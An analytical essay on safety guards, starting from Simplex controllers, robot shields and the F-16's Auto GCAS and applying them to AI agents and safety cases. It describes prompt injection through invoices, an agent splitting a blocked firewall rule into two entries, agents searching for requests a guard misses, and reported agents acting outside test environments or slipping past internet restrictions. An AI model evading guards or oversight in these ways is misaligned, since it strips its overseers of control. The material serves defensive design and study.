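The proof applies to a real machine only under five conditions:

- Somebody can write down the danger as a small, exact check.
- The guard can measure the machine's state reliably.
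- Every action passes through the guard.
- A fallback exists, and the guard can switch to it in time.
- The network cannot alter the guard.

The unanalyzed wiring in front of a strong link also had to meet conditions meant to keep the pattern out of the wiring. Here, the easiest way to see what each condition contributes is to drop it.

The component can be proved correct only if its check is stated exactly. An engineer can compare a gap with a stopping distance but cannot write a formula for "don't frighten pedestrians". An exact check can still be dangerous if it is incomplete. If Sha's checker tested only whether the output was in order and let the fast program change items, the program could replace every list with 1, 1, 1 and pass.

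If some actions bypass the guard, the network can do harm through those. For example, if the guard controls the accelerator and the brakes but the network steers directly, the car could keep plenty of room ahead and still scrape along a wall. Sha and colleagues therefore made the safety controller responsible for all communication between the untrusted programs and the rest of the system.

An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a vehicle on an empty road can, so its fallback controller has to keep it flying. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which engineers had known for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits from which the secondary one can fly it. The guard also has to run on time. If the network's calculations occupied the processor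 and delayed the guard by half a second, the vehicle in the example would travel 5 m farther and hit the wall.

The fallback's abilities can also change. On a wet road that halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², a vehicle that starts its 12 m stop as planned hits the wall at 7 m/s. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, point out that physical damage can also invalidate the original safety limits. They add a component that continuously estimates how far the machine's behavior departs from the model, and the system switches to a more robust fallback when the estimate gets too large. Their proof allows for damage, but it assumes known limits on how much damage can change the machine's behavior and how quickly one failure can follow another. It also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails.

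If the network's software can write to the guard's memory, a single wrong number there can make the guard ineffective. For example, changing the assumed braking from 5 to 50 m/s² would make the guard calculate a stopping distance of 3 m. Designers can prevent this by giving the guard its own processor or by using software that isolates the two programs, but the isolation software then needs verification too.

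### The guard's view of the world

The remaining condition, reliable measurement, causes the most trouble. The proof concerns the actual distance to the wall, but the guard has only a measurement of it. If the measurement error has a known limit, designers can make it harmless by widening the margin to cover it. If the speedometer may be off by up to 5%, the vehicle might be traveling at 10.5 m/s and need 13.1 m to stop. A radar error of up to 1 m adds another meter to the margin.

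The errors of a learned perception system have no such limit. It might place a pedestrian half a meter from where she is standing, or it might not report her at all. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why this matters for self-driving cars. A car has no instrument that directly reads the positions of other road users, so it uses neural networks to build a model of its surroundings from cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). A guard can simulate each proposed maneuver in this model and reject the unsafe ones, and engineers can assure the guard by conventional methods. But if a pedestrian is missing from the model, the guard will correctly calculate that the modeled road is clear.

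Suppose the perception network misses one obstacle in 10,000. A guard that uses the same network prevents none of the resulting collisions. A guard with its own radar prevents some, but how many depends on whether the radar and the network fail independently, as with a weapon's two safety subsystems. The radar might miss only one obstacle in 1,000 overall but one in ten of those the network misses, perhaps because both have trouble with small objects on the road. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) recommends guards to reduce a car's reliance on its networks and warns designers not to assume that failures are independent.

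Bloomfield and Rushby consider automatic emergency braking a good example of a guard that avoids learned perception. It needs a simple sensor, such as radar, and a few equations for the car's motion. They think engineers can assure it strongly for a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. However, it may brake for no reason or much harder than necessary, it may cause a collision from behind, and it does nothing about other dangers.

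To make harsh braking rarer, they would add a middle layer with its own, simpler learned model. In their example, the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Without the middle layer, the emergency brake would detect an obstruction at the last moment and stop the car hard. The middle layer would treat the object as possibly dangerous much earlier and have the car change lanes. Nobody can assure the middle layer either, but the safety claim doesn't depend on it. When it fails, the emergency brake still stops the car, but harshly.

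They also suggest giving the car several emergency systems, for settings such as highways and city traffic, and a learned selector that switches off the unsuitable ones. They expect choosing between a few types of road to be simple enough that weaker evidence would suffice. This part of the proposal is harder to accept, because a selector that mistakes a city street for a highway could switch off the emergency system needed there, and the car's safety would again depend on a neural network.

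The paper's preferred long-term solution is to make the main model itself trustworthy. The car would use its model to predict what its sensors should detect next, instead of inferring objects from images, and would treat a large prediction error as a warning. People may perceive the world in a similar way. The paper presents this as a research challenge and reports no results.

For now, guards with strong assurance are limited to dangers that a simple sensor can detect by measuring something like distance, speed, temperature or pressure. No such sensor can detect whether a child at the curb is about to run into the road.

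### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two complete systems of this kind in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. Each runs on a single computer board, which a hypervisor, a small supervising program, divides into two isolated parts. The network runs under Linux in one part, and the guard and the fallback run in the other. The network can send its commands only to the part containing the guard, not directly to the motors.

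The first machine has a rod hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm, and the controller has to keep the rod upright. The machine's state consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The network has 769 parameters and learned to balance the rod in a simulation. The guard combines the four state values into a Lyapunov-style "instability index", which is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the limit of the states from which the fallback is sure to recover. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network gets control back only when the index falls below 0.1, so that the two don't alternate rapidly.

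The guard's calculation took less than 4 microseconds. The network's slowest answer in 10,000 measurements arrived in 3.976 milliseconds, just within the 4 milliseconds allowed. A late answer is not dangerous, because the guard also switches to the fallback when no fresh command arrives. In the run that the paper shows, somebody pushed the rod hard and the network began to lose control of it. The guard switched to the fallback, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control.

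The guard as built has no complete proof, although the paper calls the method strongly grounded in theory. The guard checks the rod's present state instead of predicting its state one step ahead. In the stick example, a network that pushed the wrong way at full force for 0.1 time units would increase a lean of 0.81 to 1, the edge, so a guard that waited until 1 to act could be too late. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs the prediction. They omitted it because time and computing power were short and their recoverable set is much smaller than the true one, which leaves some margin. They never observed a failure from this cause in testing, but testing cannot guarantee that none will occur.

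The second machine is a rover that drives along a corridor about 20 m long. Its guard uses only three lidar distances, measured straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. The camera is connected only to the untrusted part. As an obstacle gets closer, the guard limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person restarts it. Nobody had equations for how the rover slides on a smooth floor, so the team determined by experiment the distances at which the guard should act. They drove the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s to check that it stopped in time. They also threw a cardboard box in front of it, which triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

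They also simulated an attacker who doubles the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave and the guard repeatedly slowed it down, but it reached the end of the corridor without a collision or an emergency stop. However, the team had kept the safety distances to the sides small, because larger ones would have caused too many needless stops in a corridor two meters wide. They justified this partly by saying that the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s, which was no longer true under the attack. A guard should not depend on any property of the component it guards, and one successful run doesn't show that the side distances are large enough at the higher speed.

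Both sets of experiments are demonstrations, and neither gives a failure rate. They show that a cheap board can run a guard fast enough and keep it separate from a network, so the harder part is choosing limits that somebody can prove.

### Shields for agents that learn by trial

A reinforcement learning agent may try an action that wrecks the machine it controls. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed guarding such agents with a *shield*. A shield specifies which actions are still safe in each situation and replaces any other action the agent chooses with a safe one.

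When the number of situations is finite, a computer can find the recoverable ones by elimination. For example, a toy car might move a whole number of cells per turn, at most three, and be able to change its speed by one before each move. If its speed is 2 and there are no free cells before a wall, it crashes even if it slows to 1, so the computer removes that situation. If its speed is 3 and there are two free cells, staying at 3 causes a crash and slowing to 2 leads to the situation just removed, so the computer removes this one too. It continues until there are no more situations to remove. From every situation that remains, at least one action leads to another that remains, and the shield allows only such actions.

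The list gets too long for a robot with many sensors. Corsi and colleagues, who proved properties of a small network that chooses a robot's actions, use a shield only where their proof has gaps. Their simulations give the following results, in percent:

| Task | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Steps changed by the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
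| Two-dimensional game | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.09 |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 73.1 | 71.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.12 |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 80.1 | 68.2 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.13 |
| Outdoor robot | 89.6 | 87.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.74 |

The zero violation counts come from at most a few hundred runs per task, so they alone show only that violations happen in less than about 1% of runs. The safety claim depends mainly on the shield's design and accurate sensors.

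For the robot with the off-the-shelf model, the shield prevented violations in 2.7% of runs but lowered the success rate by 11.9 points. It changed only about one action in 90, but an episode can last up to 500 steps, so a typical run may contain several changes. The lost successes must come from runs that would have gone well without the shield, because a run that ends in a collision fails anyway. Corsi and colleagues note that a shield finds a safe replacement for an action but not necessarily one that helps with the task, which likely explains the losses.

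### A guard for fighter pilots

The best-known guard in aviation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, protects against a human controller, the pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path over a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, rolls it upright and pulls up. The Simplex proof doesn't depend on what the untrusted controller is, and Sha gives a human example, a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine.

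Air Combat Command describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight maneuver and had less than four seconds to live when his F-16 righted itself and climbed. The system that recovered the aircraft, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop, entered service in 2014. AFRL credits it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, though that count is now some years old. This is evidence from real use, which the pendulum and rover examples lack, but a count of rescues doesn't show how often the system failed to act.

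Earlier F-16s had six systems to warn of ground collision. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and the systems often warned so early that annoyed pilots ignored them or switched them off. The developers of Auto GCAS concluded that it had to be "nuisance free". *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers kept adjusting the predicted paths and altitude buffers during testing to cover more situations and reduce needless activations.

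### The cost of caution

The ranking makes sense because pilots can turn the guard off. Suppose one guard would prevent 99% of crashes but activates so often that half the pilots turn it off. It then prevents just under 50% of crashes. A guard that activates less often and prevents 80%, and that every pilot leaves on, saves many more people. The people who run a neural network may also get annoyed by interruptions, and they can turn off its guard.

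Real emergencies are rare, so even a fairly accurate guard can be wrong most of the times it acts. If a car needs emergency braking once in 100,000 km and its guard brakes needlessly once in 1,000 km, about 99% of the guard's interventions are needless. Each intervention also carries some risk, such as the rear-end collision that Bloomfield and Rushby mention.

Designers can make a guard less cautious by assuming more about its surroundings. In city traffic at 10 m/s, cars often drive less than 13.7 m apart, and a guard that treated the car ahead like a wall would brake constantly. If the designers assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², it will travel at least another 6.25 m before stopping, and the guard needs a gap of only about 7.4 m. This makes the car usable in traffic, but the proof no longer covers the case in which the car ahead hits something and stops instantly.

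A better fallback lets the guard interrupt the network less often without reducing safety. Brakes that deliver 8 m/s² instead of 5 reduce the stopping distance from 12 m to 8.25 m, which gives the network nearly 4 m more room before the guard must intervene. Wang and colleagues similarly enlarge the recoverable set by giving the guard several fallbacks. Neither improvement requires engineers to learn anything about the network, so they can keep the proof.

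## Guarding a general-purpose AI agent

A language-model agent produces commands that an ordinary program carries out, so designers can put a guard between the two. Some of the conditions for guarding a car are easier to meet for an agent. A bank's computer reports an exact account balance, while a car has to estimate a pedestrian's position from camera images. Refusing a command is usually a safe fallback, because leaving a bill unpaid or a server unchanged rarely causes immediate harm. Designers can also run the guard on a separate computer that the agent cannot write to, though this takes more care when the agent's job is to change software.

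The other two conditions are harder to meet. Every action has to pass through the guard, and somebody has to define the danger as a small, exact check. Whether anyone can do this depends on the agent's job.

### A proof that assumes nothing about the model

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove a guard correct without assuming anything about the model behind it. Their proof concerns the *agent framework*, the ordinary program that turns the model's output into actions. The framework accepts only certain kinds of action, such as reading a named file or sending a message to an address. They represent the model as an empty procedure that may return any of these actions with any file name or address. They must then prove that the framework produces only permitted effects, whatever the procedure returns.

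The proof has two stages. The first shows that an abstract model of the framework obeys the policy after every possible sequence of actions. The second extends this result to the real code through a refinement proof, like those for Sandia's digital controllers. The verification program Dafny checked the proof for PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. Language models wrote the specification and the proof, and the safety properties were derived behind an information barrier meant to rule out properties that hold trivially.

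Users still have to trust the policy, Dafny, a little connecting code and the assumption that every outside effect passes through the framework. Bugs in the operating system are not covered. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux kernel flaw that went undisclosed for nearly a decade.

A framework can be impossible to guard even if it meets the assumption that every outside effect passes through it. If one of the actions is "run this program", the guard would have to determine what an arbitrary program does, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for that. The actions have to be narrow enough for a rule to separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

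### An agent that makes payments

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The guard passes a payment of m pounds only if the account is on an approved list and

0 < m ≤ 1,000 and s + m ≤ 5,000,

where s is the total already paid that day. The total starts at zero, and only payments that meet the condition can change it, so it never exceeds 5,000, whatever the agent tries. Every part of the condition is necessary. Without the daily total, the agent could make 200 payments of £1,000 and move £200,000. Without "0 < m", a payment of −4,000 would lower the guard's total and make room for another 4,000.

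Every theft through this agent requires a payment, just as every accidental detonation requires energy, and a simple program can measure payments. Premise 4, that no analyzable component can confine a large learned policy, is therefore false when the harm is losing more than £5,000 a day.

But the agent can make a permitted payment for a bad reason. Suppose an approved supplier sends a £900 invoice for work it never did. If the guard receives the same data as it would for an honest invoice, it has to allow both or block both. The company can give the guard more data, such as a matching order and a delivery record, but this works only if the agent cannot create those records itself. Otherwise, the guard only limits the loss, which could reach £150,000 in a 30-day month if nobody noticed.

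The false invoice could also contain a *prompt injection*, text that a model mistakes for instructions, such as a sentence telling it to pay a different account. Moon and Varshney contrast their method with CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. CaMeL uses two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program, which might find the invoice, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment. The second has no tools and extracts those two values from the invoice. An interpreter runs the program and gives each value labels, called *capabilities*, that record where it came from and who may receive it. A rule can then require the account number to come from the company's own list.

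Text in the invoice therefore cannot add a step to the program, but it can still change the values the program uses. The agent has to take the amount from the invoice, so a false charge of £900 still passes. The user also has to trust the interpreter, the rules and the first model's reading of the request.

### An agent that changes infrastructure

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an agent that has to fix a database's connection timeouts. The agent decides that a firewall is at fault and opens the database to the internet. In another example, an agent has to free up disk space and deletes a backup folder called "active" with the only current restore points in it. Both agents have permission to make changes of this kind, and their commands are correctly formed.

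A small guard can prevent the first mistake with a rule that no firewall entry may admit every internet address. But the agent, still trying to fix the timeout, might add one entry for the lower half of the addresses and another for the upper half. Each entry passes the check, but together they open the database to everyone again. To prevent this, the guard has to check the state of the whole firewall after each change, which is a simple calculation.

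Other sequences are harder to detect. A public web server usually has to reach the database, and the agent may have permission to install software on that server. If it installs a program that forwards outside requests to the database, anyone can reach the database even though no firewall entry has changed. To detect this, the guard would have to work out what the new program does. The designers could instead forbid the agent to install software, but they may need it to do that job.

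A guard can move deleted backups to a holding area for 30 days, which gives people time to notice a mistake. But this frees no disk space in the meantime, so the agent cannot do its job.

In a system designed by He and Yu, a panel of language models judges whether each proposed change makes sense in its context. The models come from different families and have roles such as security auditor or database administrator. A gate carries out the change only after verifying the panel's signed votes. In tests based on 500 scenarios, a single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The panel's median delay ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk.

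This is a large improvement, but the panel is not a small trusted component. The gate can verify that the panel approved a change, but not that the panel was right. The 0.3% rate is 3,000 times the weapon designers' limit of one in a million, and it excludes the scenarios that He and Yu considered ambiguous. They also warn that models with similar training can fail together, and that instructions hidden in the material under review could mislead the models.

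### Mistakes in the rules

A proof that a guard enforces its rules does not show that the rules are right. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) measured how often such rules are wrong. In the systems studied, a learned component decides who may do what with a company's documents and equipment. A small shield runs after it and refuses every request on a forbidden list. Engineers can verify the shield, but a person writes the list by reading the company's policy.

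One policy states that only members of the sales department can send, view or search invoices, but another part of it lets auditors read them. If the shield followed the first statement alone and refused everyone outside sales, it would lock auditors out. The word "only" applies just to its own subsection, while permissions can come from anywhere in the policy.

The researchers checked such rules against every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy. One researcher had written 23 rules from explicit restrictions, and 16 of them blocked something the policy allows. Three language models did the same task and got 63 of 109 rules wrong. Without the check, the lists of rules would have refused between 16% and 78% of permitted requests. Twelve of the models' 113 rules blocked nothing. One of these restricted "registered private receivers", although all 16 private receivers in the data were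 unregistered.

A list that blocks too much can look cautious if a developer counts only wrongly granted requests. For one policy, an unchecked list reduced these from 30% to 8% but also refused 54% of permitted requests.

The check ran in well under a second on a 2014 laptop, so there is little reason to skip it where it is possible. It requires the correct answer to every request in a form a computer can read. Nobody has a list of all the acceptable changes for the database agent, so a person has to judge each rule.

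The shield also has no effect on requests that aren't on its list. In a test with an invented policy, the learned component granted 27.6% of the unlisted forbidden requests both with and without the shield.

### An agent that gives advice

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, proposes a test for language models that advise chemical plant operators. The test assesses the action a model recommends separately from its diagnosis. A model might correctly recognize that a reactor is losing its cooling but still recommend a dangerous action because it relied on a suspect flow reading.

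The model's answer becomes a structured record with fields for the action, the evidence and the model's authority. The record has to pass five checks:

- it is complete and fits the plant's data;
- its evidence is valid and current;
- it addresses the relevant hazard;
- the plant's procedures and the model's authority permit the action;
- the predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A record that fails any check gets no overall score, so a good explanation cannot make up for a forbidden action. The plant's rules fix how far ahead the last check looks, which keeps a model from choosing a period that ends before the damage appears. Recommendations to verify a reading, hold off or escalate the decision count as valid actions. In one case about a distillation column, the model lacks the authority to intervene and has to escalate.

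ADMITBench tests models before use. It covers only two plants, people supply its rules, and Misra and colleagues report no results for any model. Still, a plant could use similar checks in a guard. For example, a small component could exactly enforce the rule that a model with advisory authority never issues a command to open a valve.

It could not prevent misleading advice. Suppose the model recommends inspecting a pump, which is permitted and sensible, but does not mention that pressure in a nearby tank is rising. Every statement in the record may be true, yet the operator may look in the wrong place. Constant reassurance could also teach operators to ignore alarms. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that such effects need studies with real operators, and Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from what their method can guarantee.

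The designers could show operators only the structured record and hide the rest of the model's text. This would remove many opportunities to mislead operators, but it would also remove the explanation they need in order to disagree with the model. Premise 4 still holds for misleading advice, because the harm happens through a person's beliefs, which no simple device can measure.

### Accidents do not search

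Unlike a fire, an agent looks for ways to finish its task, and it learns from a refusal which way doesn't work. The agent that opened the firewall in two steps need not have had any bad intention. It was blocked while pursuing its goal and tried the next thing that might work.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's test with the invented policy shows how much this can matter. They corrupted the description of each request before it reached the shield, which made the shield miss 26.8% of the requests on its list. With an ordinarily trained component behind the shield, the system granted only 0.09% of the listed requests, because the component usually refused the ones that the shield missed. With a component that approved everything, the system granted all 26.8%, about 300 times as many. Even that component did not search for requests that the shield would miss, whereas an agent that could choose its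 requests might send only those.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their test environments.

The proof of the £5,000 limit still holds if an agent searches for requests that the guard wrongly passes, but a measured failure rate gives no such assurance. If a guard wrongly passes one request in 10,000, an agent that tries requests at random needs 10,000 attempts on average to get one through, and an agent that learns from refusals may need far fewer. A strong link locks after one wrong event, but a guard that locked after one refusal would be useless because honest agents also make mistakes. The guard could instead call a person after ten refusals. Ten random attempts would have about a 0.1% chance of success.

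### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) presents the most ambitious plan for such guards, which would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee using three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. A *specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* must establish that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guard that stopped a vehicle before a wall is a small example, with the braking equation as its world model.

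The world model does not have to be complete. Defending the plan in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann explains that the model's predictions can be vague as long as they are true. Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts and the model predicts a load between 60 and 80. If an AI proposes to send another 15 megawatts through the line, the verifier accepts because the load would be at most 95. It would reject adding 25, even though this would be harmless if the load was below 75.

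The guarantee fails if the load can reach 90 megawatts on a hot day, because the accepted plan would then put 105 megawatts through the line. Ammann would add a monitor that compares the predictions with what happens and switches to a fallback when they disagree. At 81 megawatts, the operators would learn that the model was wrong while the line still had some capacity left.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build good enough world models, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules and nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He points out that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander's computer covered its software, not the landing. On starting conditions, Ammann answers that a bound needs much less data than an exact prediction, as in the race between the weak link and the strong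 link.

Her answer is less convincing for biology. She suggests that one could guarantee that a virus is harmless by modeling how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting any virus that might enter them. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A bound is useful only if somebody knows enough to be sure that it holds, and nobody yet knows enough about how proteins behave in a living body.

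A learned world model would not avoid the problem. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions alone do not make such a model safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, memory or evaluation of plans. An AI that searches for plans could also favor plans that look safe only because the model is wrong about them.

The specification has similar difficulties. Ammann's plan needs only a list of states that a system must not enter, such as an overloaded line, rather than a definition of everything people value. That answers the objection for power grids, but she agrees that it does not work for chatbots. A reader of *In response to critiques* also asked how anyone could bound human psychology the way one bounds a temperature, since the plan is supposed to address AI systems that might exploit human psychology.

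*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a theoretical limit. No fixed verifier can certify every acceptable case once the cases are complex enough, however much computing power it has. This doesn't make a guard less safe, because it can reject whatever it cannot certify, but it does make the guard less useful, because some of the rejected cases will be acceptable.

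### Whether narrow domains are enough

Ammann replies to the critics that guarantees in narrow domains could still provide much of the value. Her examples are power grids, supply chains and the software that runs critical infrastructure. Many narrow systems, each with its own world model, could together cover a wide range of applications.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that divides authority similarly. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine can veto them, and established physics software makes the final decision. In simulations of airflow around unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share of runs that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74%. This is the company's own result, and it measures usefulness rather than safety. But it shows that a model can do valuable work without making the final decision, in a field that already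 has trusted physics software.

The British research agency ARIA funds a program based on the guaranteed-safe plan, and the program has moved in the same direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple, then the program's director, dropped its plan to develop specialized AI systems for this purpose because general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, adds that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The program moved £18 million to tools for mathematical modeling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

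Dalrymple's leading example is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. It protects the infrastructure instead of confining the AI, so it also works against human attackers and does not need the cooperation of whoever runs the AI. But it blocks only one route of attack, and an agent with a stolen password could still log in as an operator.

Readers of Ammann's reply disagreed about how much this would achieve. One thought it laughable that anybody could specify and verify safety properties that matter, while another thought part of the plan was worth keeping for the better software security alone. The reader who asked about psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work such guarantees could cover. They could probably cover a substantial share of the work in factories and power grids, where engineers already write down limits for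 their equipment. They would likely cover a much smaller share of the work done by general-purpose agents, because people buy these agents largely to avoid specifying each task in advance.

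## What safety case each design can support

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument has to combine proofs, tests and expert opinions, which do not by themselves settle whether anyone should use the system. The context matters because a network reliable enough to sort holiday photographs may be far too unreliable to steer a car.

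### Claims, evidence and argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the usual structure of a safety case in *Assurance of AI Systems*. A *claim* states a property of the system or its surroundings. *Evidence* is an observation, measurement or experiment that directly supports a claim. The *argument* is the reasoning that shows why smaller claims together establish a larger one, up to a single top claim.

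The claim that an elevator will not fall with people in it might rest, for example, on two smaller claims, that the cable can hold ten times the full load and that a brake stops the cabin if the cable breaks. An engineer can test both. But if the same beam holds up the cable and the brake's rails, both tests can succeed and the elevator can still fall when the beam gives way. The mistake is that the argument leaves out the beam, and more tests of the cable would not reveal it.

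Bloomfield and Rushby also list what engineers must show about a design after checking that its safety requirements cover the hazards. The specification must meet the requirements, the finished system must meet the specification, and anything in the system that no requirement calls for must be harmless. An example is the unused part of a large software library that someone installs to get a few trigonometric functions. A language model contains much more of this surplus than a strong link, which has hardly any. A company that wants a model to copy totals from invoices may get one that can also write malware.

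Doubt about the argument can matter more than the number in the top claim. Suppose engineers claim that a system fails at most once in a million uses. They are 95% confident that their argument is sound, and they think the system would fail once in a thousand uses if it is not. The overall probability of failure is then up to

0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 20,000. That is 50 times the claimed limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. A safety case is therefore most useful when it shows readers which step they should doubt most.

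### Three cases side by side

The safety cases below are heavily simplified. The two for a learned model are invented and concern an agent that pays a company's suppliers. Both have the same top claim and differ only in how they support it. The basis for each step is in parentheses.

| | Strong links in a weapon | Learned model alone | Learned model behind a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | An accident has at most a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the weapon | The agent pays out more than £5,000 on at most one day in a million | The agent pays out more than £5,000 on at most one day in a million |
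| Step 1 | Exactly one sequence of 24 events opens each switch (proof) | In 3 million simulated days, the agent never paid out more than £5,000 (tests) | The guard's rule never lets a day's total exceed £5,000 (proof) |
| Step 2 | An accident will hardly ever produce that sequence (proof for simple kinds of dependence, judgment for the rest) | The program that added up the simulated payments was correct (proof) | The guard's computer follows the rule (proof for the code, tests for the hardware) |
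| Step 3 | The barrier and the switches keep energy out until the weak link has failed (physics, with tests of the parts) | The model and its instructions will stay the same (judgment) | The agent cannot alter the guard or its records (tests and judgment) |
| Step 4 | An accident that defeats one safety subsystem will rarely defeat the other (judgment). *Weakest step* | The agent will treat real invoices, including fraudulent ones, as it treated the simulated ones (judgment). *Weakest step* | No payment can leave the company except through the guard (tests and judgment). *Weakest step* |

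The weakest step in each case rests at least partly on judgment, but the consequences of a mistake in that step differ between the cases. If each of the weapon's safety subsystems fails once in 10,000 accidents, and the designers are completely wrong about the subsystems' independence, the probability of an accidental detonation is 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times too high, but the probability cannot be higher still unless another step is also wrong.

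The safety case for the model alone has no such guaranteed minimum. If real invoices differ from the simulated ones in some way that matters, the 3 million simulated days don't show how often the agent would overpay in real use. A fraudster who finds wording that gets the agent to overpay could succeed every day.

With a guard, a mistake in the weakest step matters only if the agent finds the way around the guard. An agent that can send email might, for example, ask an accountant to make a payment by hand. Builders of much larger barriers have missed such routes. The blogger Zvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. The company with the payment agent can do better because it needs to block only one kind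 of action. It can have its bank reject any payment that lacks the guard's digital signature, including one an accountant makes by hand.

The top claim can also be the wrong one to make, just as faulty requirements have led to modern aircraft accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the Boeing 737 MAX an egregious example. Two of the planes crashed after flight-control software reacted to a single faulty sensor, a hazard nobody had properly dealt with. For the payment agent, the company can decide fairly easily how large a daily loss it can bear. But if the agent also advises on contracts, and the top claim becomes "the agent's advice never leads the company into a ruinous contract", the guard has no rule to enforce. The tests also get weaker, because no simple program can count bad advice the way it adds up payments.

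### Safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a strong safety case should not rest on a learned component. In what they call the *dependability* perspective, engineers must thoroughly understand the critical parts of a system. They consider this infeasible for learned parts, whose behavior is developed experimentally from a limited set of examples and whose workings are opaque. They therefore recommend that designers trust learned parts as little as possible and surround them with layers of simpler systems, some of which engineers can assure by conventional methods.

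Bloomfield and Rushby's report, revised in 2025, considers three strategies: keeping faults out of a system, catching faults before they cause a failure, and recovering from the failure. Aircraft software relies mainly on keeping faults out. Bloomfield and Rushby rule this out as the main strategy for learned components and call the plan for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative. That leaves guards, which catch faults, and recovery, which is acceptable only where people can tolerate some failures.

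Nuclear power stations already have the kind of layers that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for self-driving cars. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if the plant leaves a safe range, and a shutdown system stops the plant if it violates safety limits. The safety case depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, which saves money and reduces disruption.

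Designers can also change the job so that a simple guard is enough. An autonomous shuttle bus that shares the road with pedestrians needs learned perception, but giving it its own isolated track removes that need. For some purposes, a drone is safe enough if it stays within a set block of airspace, which a conventional navigation system can check.

Human supervision is a less reliable safety layer than it seems. In 1989 the pilots of a British Midland flight shut down the wrong engine because smoke in the cabin misled them about which one was damaged. Several instruments indicated the correct engine, but the pilots kept to their first belief, and 47 people died. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, so a safety case that relies on a person to check the system needs evidence that the check is reliable.

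Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers should pursue the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They think that aligning an opaque model, which means making it act as people intend, is intractable, while building a safe system around it is only difficult. They want regulators to assess the deployed system in its context and to require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms for high-risk uses.

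Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is harder for a generic language-model agent that writes software, does research or answers letters, because people can't easily specify what counts as correct or check for it. They expect that checking such outputs will often take more AI. A guard that contains a learned judge puts an untrusted component back into the part that was supposed to be trusted.

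### The case for a trustworthy model

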